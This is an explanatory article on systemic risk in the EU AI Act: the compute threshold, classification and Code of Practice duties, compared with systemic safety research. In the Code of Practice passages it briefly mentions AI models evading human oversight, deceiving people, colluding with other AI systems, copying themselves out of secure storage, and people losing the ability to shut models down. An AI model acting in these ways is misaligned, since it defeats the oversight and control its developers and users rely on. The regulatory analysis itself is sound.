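# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and systemic safety in machine learning safety research

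## Why does "systemic" mean two things in discussions of AI?

Systemic safety is mostly not a remedy for systemic risk, though the names could suggest that it is. "Systemic risk" is a legal category in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. The Act applies it to certain models and places duties on the companies behind them. For example, a company that offers one of the most capable AI models in the Union must assess that model's systemic risk. "Systemic safety" is a research programme in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. It deals with what surrounds a model, meaning the organisations that run it, the software it works with, and the habits and pressures of the people in charge. A researcher who trains a program to spot intruders in a hospital's computer network is working on systemic safety.

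The Act's category applies only to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different applications. A large language model that can draft letters, translate them and write software fits this definition, while a program that only reads number plates does not. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet been placed on the market.

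The provider is the company, person or public body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, even if it charges nothing. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model is not the provider of that model, but it is part of the model's value chain, which consists of the businesses that develop the model, build products on it or use those products. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change these definitions.

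Safety researchers took their vocabulary from engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed it from the study of accidents in high-risk industries. A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Hendrycks and Mazeika combine the three in a formula:

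Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant that might leak. Using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from where people live reduces exposure, and giving the workers protective clothing reduces their vulnerability. Each measure lowers the risk even if the other two factors stay the same. They also give a longer version of the formula, which divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident, so the same leak is a smaller risk in a town with a good fire brigade.

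The plant also illustrates what these researchers mean by "systemic". The toxic material in the tanks is an inherent hazard, one the plant poses by its nature. A management that skips inspections to meet a production target is a systemic hazard, one that comes from the wider sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and other technology around it. The Act's general definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, is coarser. A regulator could use it to rate the plant's risk without knowing whether the danger came from the chemicals, the site or the management.

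### The older meaning from finance

Economists were writing about systemic risk decades before "systemic risk" or "systemic safety" appeared in discussions of AI, and many readers will assume the economists' meaning without noticing. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the idea gained prominence after the Great Depression, was formalized in the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s, and entered policy with a 1990 report for the central banks of the Group of Ten countries.

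*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives one of the most cited definitions, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to the breakdown of single parts. The sign of this risk is that the parts move together, as when bank failures cluster in one country or across several, or the prices of many securities drop at the same time. *Notes from the Vault*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, calls this probably the best definition to date but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For instance, it is hard to tell whether the run on the British bank Northern Rock in the 2007–2008 crisis put the financial system at risk of a breakdown.

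Kaufman and Scott found that people used "systemic risk" for three different ideas. A *big shock* hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. In a *domino chain*, one institution fails and cannot pay its creditors, some of which then fail too, and so on. In a *common shock*, one bank suffers heavy losses, and depositors and lenders become suspicious of other banks with similar holdings. They withdraw their money from sound and unsound banks alike until they can tell which are which.

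Most people picture a domino chain, as in this example with invented figures. Bank A fails, and Bank B loses 60 million euros as a result. B has only 20 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, so it fails too and is 40 million short. Suppose Bank C is last in line to be repaid by B and therefore bears the whole shortfall. C has 25 million of capital. It fails, 15 million short, and that loss falls on Bank D. D has 30 million of capital, so it survives with half of it left, and the chain stops.

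The loss shrank at each step, from 60 to 40 to 15 million, because each bank's capital absorbed some of it. As Kaufman and Scott stress, a cascade continues only while the loss exceeds the next bank's capital. If B had held 65 million in capital, no bank after A would have failed. B and C were in no trouble before A failed, which is a large part of why people fear such chains.

Chain reactions of bank failures are rare, on the evidence that Kaufman and Scott collected. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, which prevented a chain reaction, but congressional staff calculated what would have happened otherwise. With a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual figure, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital.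 At ten cents, none would have. Trouble did spread between American banks, but almost only to those that held similar assets and faced the same shock. This evidence predates 2003, so it excludes the 2008 crisis, and it comes mostly from one country. Still, it is a reason for caution about the domino model, because common shocks appear to be more frequent and can harm many banks without one failure causing another.

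After 2008 the term became firmly established in EU law. In 2010 the Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to oversee the financial system as a whole. The law that created it, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk as a "risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy of the Union or a member state and the functioning of the internal market. Lawmakers revised the wording in 2019. For the comparison with AI, it matters that the potential harm must reach beyond finance, so a collapse that could harm only the financial sector would not qualify. It also matters that systemic importance is a matter of degree and is not limited to the largest institutions, since every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

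Discussions of AI also use "systemic risk" in this financial sense. In December 2025 the Board's scientific advisers published a report on whether features of AI create or amplify systemic risks in the financial system, according to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). Someone who searches for "AI" and "systemic risk" will therefore find both work on the stability of banks and work on the AI Act's category of models.

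### Extent, spread and origin

"Systemic" can describe how far the damage reaches, how it spreads, or where the danger comes from. A banking panic that begins with reckless lending across a whole industry would be systemic in all three senses, which makes the differences easy to overlook. Other cases are systemic in only one or two of them.

Harm can extend across a whole system without spreading from one part to another. For example, a sudden jump in interest rates could hurt every bank in a country on the same day without any bank passing the damage to another. Kaufman and Scott point out that calling a big shock systemic because of its size doesn't explain how its effects spread, or whether they spread at all.

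A chain of failures can also affect only a small part of the system. Kaufman and Scott cite a simulation of lending between American banks in early 1998, in which the largest borrower fails and its creditors lose 40 percent of what they lent it. Between two and six other banks then become insolvent, but together they held less than 1 percent of all bank assets.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how a danger can be systemic in origin. According to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competitive pressure among the systemic factors. The danger came in large part from the conditions under which people built and approved the aircraft, so a safety engineer would readily call its source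 systemic. An economist would hardly call this systemic risk, because one crash did not cause the other and air travel as a whole did not break down.

Finance, then, uses the word for extent and spread, and is fairly relaxed about origin. In Kaufman and Scott's account of the chain, Bank A may default for any reason whatever, and Hacker and colleagues note that the initial shock can come from inside the system or from outside. (The European Systemic Risk Board's mandate is narrower here, since it concerns risks that arise from developments within the financial system.)

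The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), stresses extent. It requires a significant impact on the Union market and adds that the risk can spread at scale along the value chain. Hacker and colleagues describe this spread as vertical, from a model down into the services that others build on it. A flaw in one model could appear in a thousand products without any of those products causing another to fail, which is closer to a common shock than to one bank's failure causing another's. The definition also places the origin of the risk in the model itself, by requiring that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

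Safety research stresses where a danger originates, and it locates that origin in how people and institutions handle AI. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues list systemic safety as one of four research areas, alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. A systemic hazard in this sense can be quite small, and it need not work through a cascade. Hendrycks and Mazeika do discuss cascades, and they recommend loose coupling, which means connecting the parts of a system so that one failure does not quickly set off the next. Loose coupling protects an engineered system roughly as capital protects a bank. But they warn against explaining accidents as a single cause followed by a row of consequences, which is the form of the domino chain, finance's most familiar image of systemic risk. Such explanations leave out feedback loops and indirect causes such as a poor safety culture.

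The Act locates the origin of systemic risk mainly in the model, while the safety research locates it mainly in the model's surroundings. A reader who knows the term from banking is likely to misjudge both uses. Such a reader will expect a "model with systemic risk" to be one on which hundreds of services depend, but the Act's definition starts from what the model can do. The same reader will expect "systemic safety" to mean work on stopping cascading failures, and may be surprised to find researchers concerned with whether a laboratory's managers listen to bad news.

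## What makes a model one "with systemic risk" under the EU AI Act?

The Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. At present, classification depends mostly on the amount of computation used to train the model. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model belongs in the category, and a provider that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Providers of models in the category have extra duties under Article 55, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

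The category was a late addition to the Act. The initial draft did not include general-purpose models, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, which links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI (programs that produce text, images and other content). Bertuzzi (2026), of the news service MLex, dates the compute threshold to 2023, so the threshold reflects that year's technology.

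The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the fullest account of how the rules work. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will follow the guidelines in doing so, so a provider that reads the Act differently takes a risk.

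### The definition in Article 3(65)

Hacker and colleagues read Article 3(65) as setting three conditions, all of which a risk must meet to count as systemic. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other and does not mention danger. A model that led the field in translation and mathematics would seem to meet it as easily as one that led in finding weaknesses in computer networks. The Act addresses danger in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk.

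Under the definition, an impact on the Union market can come from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so no one needs to have been harmed yet. Because reach is only one of the alternatives, a provider cannot dismiss the risk just by showing that its model has few users.

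Hacker and colleagues find the reference to a market awkward, since some serious harms have little to do with commerce. Large-scale discrimination violates people's dignity and their right to equal treatment, but its effect on trade may be indirect. A commercial reading of "Union market" is still possible, because the Act's legal basis is a treaty article that lets the Union harmonise rules for its internal market, and the Act has roots in product safety law. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market is built by law and fundamental rights are part of how it is built. They note that the definition itself mentions market impact due to negative effects on fundamental rights, but admit that this is not conclusive, because the wording still requires an effect on the market. However, under the commercial reading an epidemic would count only through its cost to business,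 which would be odd in a law that aims to protect health and fundamental rights.

The condition about the value chain probably excludes very little. The risk only has to be capable of spreading, and any general-purpose model can become part of many applications.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Most of the difficulty comes from the words "specific to". Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read them, which can be called the category, level and presence readings.

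On the category reading, a risk is systemic only if the whole type of risk is unique to the most advanced models. Very few risks would qualify. Older models can also help to some extent with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or bioterrorism, so none of these would be a systemic risk.

Under the level reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher for them than for less advanced models. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model causes 10 million euros of expected damage a year by helping attackers, and a leading model causes 200 million. The risk from attackers then qualifies, although both models pose it. Suppose also that employers use both models to sort job applications, and that either model would cause 300 million euros of expected damage a year through discrimination. This risk is larger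 but does not qualify, because it is no higher for the leading model.

The presence reading is the broadest. A risk would only have to arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, such as generating text and images, even if many other models have them too. Large-scale discrimination could therefore count, and so could hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as true.

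Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation, which would make little sense if the term covered skills that nearly every model has. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary and helps providers show compliance, describes them narrowly, with examples such as cyber offence. The level reading also fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity.

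Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain their reasons, also counts against the presence reading. Lawmakers wrote there that systemic risks increase with model capabilities, which suggests a matter of degree. This argument is fairly strong, but part of the recital counts against the level reading too. Lawmakers also wrote that the risks increase with a model's reach, and they gave the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example. Under the level reading, such content does not count as a systemic risk whenever older models are just as bad. A recital cannot override an article, but a court that adopted the level reading would have to explain why lawmakers named an example that their own definition often excludes.

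### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The model can have high-impact capabilities, under point (a) of the first paragraph, or the Commission can designate it, under point (b). Point (a) calls for evaluation with benchmarks and other technical tools. This test would be hard to apply on its own, because a company would have to know how its model compares with those of its leading rivals. Lawmakers therefore added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

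A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers that may have a decimal point. The threshold is ten million billion billion of them. For many large language models, the guidelines offer a simple approximation:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, usually words or parts of words. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to calculate how the parameter should change takes about four more.

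Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the threshold, so the presumption applies. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data comes out lower:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is a little under two-thirds of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

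The number of users doesn't affect this calculation. If the smaller model served half the adults in Europe and the larger one had a thousand customers, the presumption would still cover only the larger one.

A company can instead estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half capacity. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 operations in just over 23 days. The Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, put the cost of training at this scale at tens of millions of euros.

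The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. This margin does not affect either example above, but if the estimate were 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

What a company includes in the total can matter more than the rounding. The count is cumulative, so it covers initial training, later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a company has a model write 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If a developer used another 4 × 10^24 operations to improve the 70-billion-parameter model before release, the model's total would rise to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

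Some computation does not count, such as that used for safety tests, which do not make the model more capable. A company that uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also need not include the computation used to train the larger model, even though much of the smaller model's ability may come from that training.

Exclusions like this one weaken the link between the number and what a model can do. Under recital 111, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but a company can estimate it fairly easily, even before training begins. Hacker and colleagues note that advances in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good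 results, have already put the approach in doubt. Developers can now get more capability from the same amount of computation.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The provider of a large model will usually learn this before training starts, because it has to reserve chips and plan the work in advance. The Commission therefore expects it to estimate the total computation before the main training run. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission before training began. The provider of the smaller model would not have to notify, but it would have to track its computation in case later training took the model over the threshold.

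In the notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. The provider may also argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

The simpler argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computation used to train it. The training run might have gone badly, for example. The provider would submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training was not over, along with details of the model's design and data. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also looks at how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 3.6 × 10^25.

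A provider may also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category, though this may be the most natural argument to make. Safeguards count later, as part of the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

Submitting arguments does not suspend any obligations. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra obligations apply from the date the model first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

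### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Article 51 classifies a model as one with systemic risk if it meets "any" of two conditions, which suggests that high-impact capabilities alone are enough. The guidelines follow this wording, and according to the Commission, the classification applies as soon as a model meets either condition.

Hacker and colleagues think this reading goes too far, because it would classify every one of the most advanced models as systemically risky, even one with near-perfect guardrails that posed no such risk. They argue that, given the purpose and structure of the rules, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also present a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), which sets separate conditions on market impact and spread.

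The most plausible view is that high-impact capabilities are enough by default for a model to be classified as one with systemic risk, and that the absence of systemic risk is a defence. Article 52 allows for a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk, and provides that such a model should not be classified as one with systemic risk. If capabilities always settled the classification, a provider that admitted them would have nothing left to argue. But the provider has to show that its case is exceptional, and the obligations apply in the meantime.

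The Commission's position on safeguards directly contradicts the guardrails example. The Commission reasons that a risk under control is still a risk, and that somebody has to keep controlling it. This makes sense for a model whose guardrails a user might later get around, but it leaves the defence rather narrow. A provider would have to show that something about the model other than its protections, perhaps an unusual profile of strengths and weaknesses, keeps the risk low.

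### Designation and reach

The Commission can designate a model that the compute presumption does not cover, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

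According to Hacker and colleagues, only one of these criteria concerns compute. In its questions and answers, the Commission mentions a model's number of users, scalability and access to tools, as well as evaluations of its capabilities. Recital 111, excerpted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also includes the quality or size of the training data. The Commission could therefore still classify the 70-billion-parameter model with a vast number of users as one with systemic risk, even though the presumption doesn't cover it.

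If systemic risk must, by definition, be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it is hard to see how a less capable model could present it just by being popular. In its questions and answers, the Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and cites Article 3(65). But the idea of equivalent impact comes from Article 51, not Article 3(65). The Commission has a reasonable case for reading the two articles together, since a power to designate models for their impact would otherwise have little use. The provider of a popular but less capable model could still argue in court that the model doesn't meet the definition.

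How much weight a model's reach should carry is also unsettled. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, obtained an external study on this from Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). But in February 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that, according to an internal document, the Commission had moved the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) adds that this may or may not rule out the Commission adopting something on the subject in 2026.

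Providers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation based on Annex XIII, but only after six months and with new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model. The obligations then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

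### A moving frontier and a fixed threshold

Which models count as "most advanced" changes over time. A model that was among the best in the world in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, even if it hasn't changed. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem. When better models appear, an older one is no longer among the most advanced and may lose its classification, even if just as many people use it for the same things and it is no less dangerous. If progress stalls and many companies' models reach a similar level, it becomes unclear which ones are "most advanced".

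One justification for the relative standard, which the Commission notes in its questions and answers, is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, while models that push the state of the art may bring new risks. A capability that is worrying when only one company has it may be less so once defenders have it too. But adaptation takes work and may not happen, and the definition stops counting an older model as part of the frontier whether or not society has adapted to it.

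In practice, an older model may stay in the category longer than this objection implies. The presumption depends on the computation used to train a model, which does not shrink as rivals improve. A provider can argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, which compares the model with others at that time. Article 52 lets providers request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model under Annex XIII, but it describes no similar request for a model that entered the category through the presumption and has since fallen behind.

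Because the threshold is fixed, it also catches more and more models that are far behind the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that fills in or adjusts details of a law. LexisNexis lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026, after lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act.

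Raising the compute threshold would again make the standard change over time. If the Commission set it at 10^26, the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer fall under the presumption, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. The Commission would then have to show that those capabilities still matched the frontier, or designate the model as having systemic risk. Keeping the current threshold would avoid this, but more companies would have to argue that their models are exceptions. The Commission could also add benchmarks, which would track capabilities more closely than compute does, but only if the benchmarks kept up with the models.

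### A biology model outside the category

These rules apply only to general-purpose models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that this restriction leaves out a kind of model that could help someone develop a biological weapon.

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. It works with a protein's amino acid chain, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest, much as a language model predicts missing words. Researchers can use it to design and compare thousands of proteins on a computer before making any in a laboratory. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it for research. The other two, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through an online service with safety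 filters.

Qureshi and colleagues assessed the danger using a seven-step model of a biological attack, from the first intention to the release of the agent. They concluded that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these qualitative judgements on the model's documentation, without experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The legal problem remains whoever is right, because even clear evidence of danger would not make a model of this kind general-purpose.

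It is unclear whether ESM3 has the "significant generality" that the Act requires. It can generate protein sequences, predict structures and label functions, but these tasks all belong to one field. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general, which favours including ESM3. However, the typical examples in recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

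The Commission's guidelines appear to exclude ESM3 from the definition of a general-purpose model. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. ESM3 doesn't take in or produce human language. It looks more like the models trained specifically to simulate weather or physical systems, which the Commission lists as falling outside the definition, than like a chatbot.

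The smallest version may also fail the computation test. Qureshi and colleagues write that its training took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, on 771 billion tokens. But this version has 1.4 billion parameters, for which the Commission's approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below the threshold of 10^23. For the version with 98 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the approximation gives about 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure may belong to that version. If so, the guidelines would still not cover the smallest version, which is the easiest to obtain, even if the language requirement were deleted.

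Even by the higher figure, ESM3 is far below 10^25, so it would count as a model with systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII offers some support for designation, because it mentions biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Lawmakers seem to have had biological risks in mind when they wrote the criteria for systemic risk, but those criteria are never applied to many biological models because the models fail the Commission's test for generality.

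Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, provided that the Commission first interprets "generality" more broadly. They would also have the Commission revise its guidelines, which it can do without new legislation. Under the current guidelines, a model that fails the indicative test already still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not settle whether tasks that all concern proteins can be distinct enough.

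## What does the Act require once a model is in that category?

A company may offer a model with systemic risk in the Union, but Article 55(1) of the Act requires it to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must always assess four named risks and also search for others. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent providers several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

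### Four duties for the provider

Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", along with their sources. These risks may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use, so the provider has to consider what customers might do with the model as well as its own development work.

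The provider must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Finally, it must give the model and the machines that hold it adequate protection against cyberattack.

All four duties fall on the provider, and the risks it must address are those that stem from its model. Suppose a criminal uses a leading model to break into a hospital's computers. The provider should have assessed and reduced the risk that its model would help with such attacks. Article 55 places no duty on the hospital, even if its staff had ignored software updates for years. It also places none on a separate firm whose chatbot gave the criminal access to the model. Other laws may bind both.

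The Code of Practice describes how a provider can meet these duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 and hosts the official copy on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Its safety and security chapter covers Article 55 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Following the chapter does not conclusively prove that a provider has met its legal duties.

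### From identifying a risk to deciding on it

Signatories first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company will assess and reduce systemic risk. They must finish it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They then carry out a full assessment of the model, also before release.

Providers first identify the systemic risks that stem from the model and write scenarios of how each could come about. A cyberattack scenario might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to find a flaw in popular payroll software and then attacks hundreds of companies.

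Signatories then analyse each risk. They gather information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and test the model itself. They work out how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

Signatories then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They have a great deal of freedom here, because each company sets and justifies its own criteria. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, and at least one tier must be above the one the model has reached. For instance, a company might place a model in tier 1 if it can help a beginner carry out a known attack, and in tier 2 if it can break into well-defended systems without help. The company might accept the risk from a tier 1 model as long as filters block the most dangerous requests, but accept the risk from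 a tier 2 model only if access is limited to customers the company has vetted.

A model that falls just short of tier 2 in testing may still need the stricter treatment. Signatories must include a safety margin because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, those abilities may improve later, and users may find ways around the protections.

If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it. The company could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release the model to a few users at first. It could also withhold the model or withdraw it from the market. The company then repeats the assessment, starting with identification, because a change to the model may create a new risk.

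Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only once they have found the systemic risks acceptable. This rule could stop a company from developing a model any further, but the company decides whether it has met its own criteria. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the company kept to those criteria, but it is much harder to judge whether they were demanding enough.

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could make that explanation fail, and how the signatory tested the model. The chapter does not require the office's approval before release. For its most capable models, a signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months, and sooner if a serious incident or a new capability undermines the explanation.

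### Incidents and stolen models

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights law. The deadline runs from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement, even if the incident happened months earlier. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

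The security commitment is meant to prevent unauthorized access to the model itself. Signatories name the attackers they intend to keep out, who must include outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros and no existing access to the company. Signatories must also prepare for insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models that copy themselves out of secure storage.

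The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends when a company publishes its model's parameters, although the company still has to address the risks of publication under the rest of the chapter.

### How Appendix 1 narrows down the risks

Appendix 1 of the chapter contains the material for identifying systemic risks. It starts with five broad types of risk from the definition in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, threats to privacy, harm to animals and the concentration of power.

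A risk of one of these types is a systemic risk only if it also has three essential characteristics, which are the conditions in Article 3(65) on high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread.

Signatories also look at six contributing characteristics:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks.
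- Its effects are hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Readers from finance will recognise the chain reaction, but here it is only one of several considerations, and a risk can be systemic without it. Even a risk that could set off a long chain of failures would not qualify if it were no greater for the most advanced models than for older ones, at least on the level reading of "specific to".

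The appendix then covers the sources of systemic risk, meaning the factors that could give rise to it. Some are capabilities, such as planning far ahead, evading human oversight or automating AI research. Others are propensities, or ways a model tends to behave, such as showing discriminatory bias or colluding with other AI systems. A model's ability to deceive people doesn't determine how often it misleads them.

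The remaining sources have more to do with the setting. They include the number of users, the level of human oversight, how well defenders can keep up with attackers, and the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect. In the engineering terms that Hendrycks and Mazeika use, the appendix therefore covers exposure and vulnerability as well as hazards. Signatories consider these sources to judge the risk from a model, but they have no general duty to make the environment less vulnerable.

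Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** The model could enable an attack or accident with such materials, for example by making a weapon much easier for a malicious person to develop.
- **Loss of control:** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
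- **Harmful manipulation:** The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised persuasion.

For these four risks, a company cannot conclude that the risk is not systemic, but it can still find that its particular model poses a low and therefore acceptable risk. It must also define capability tiers for each of the four. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

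### Large-scale discrimination as an example

Measure 2.1(1) sets out a three-step search that can bring a risk outside the four into the assessment. Suppose thousands of employers use one company's leading model to rank job applicants, and the company suspects that the model disadvantages older applicants.

The company first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The list should include discrimination, because non-discrimination is among the examples that signatories must draw on. To make the list, the company also considers research, what it has learned from monitoring the model, reports of incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

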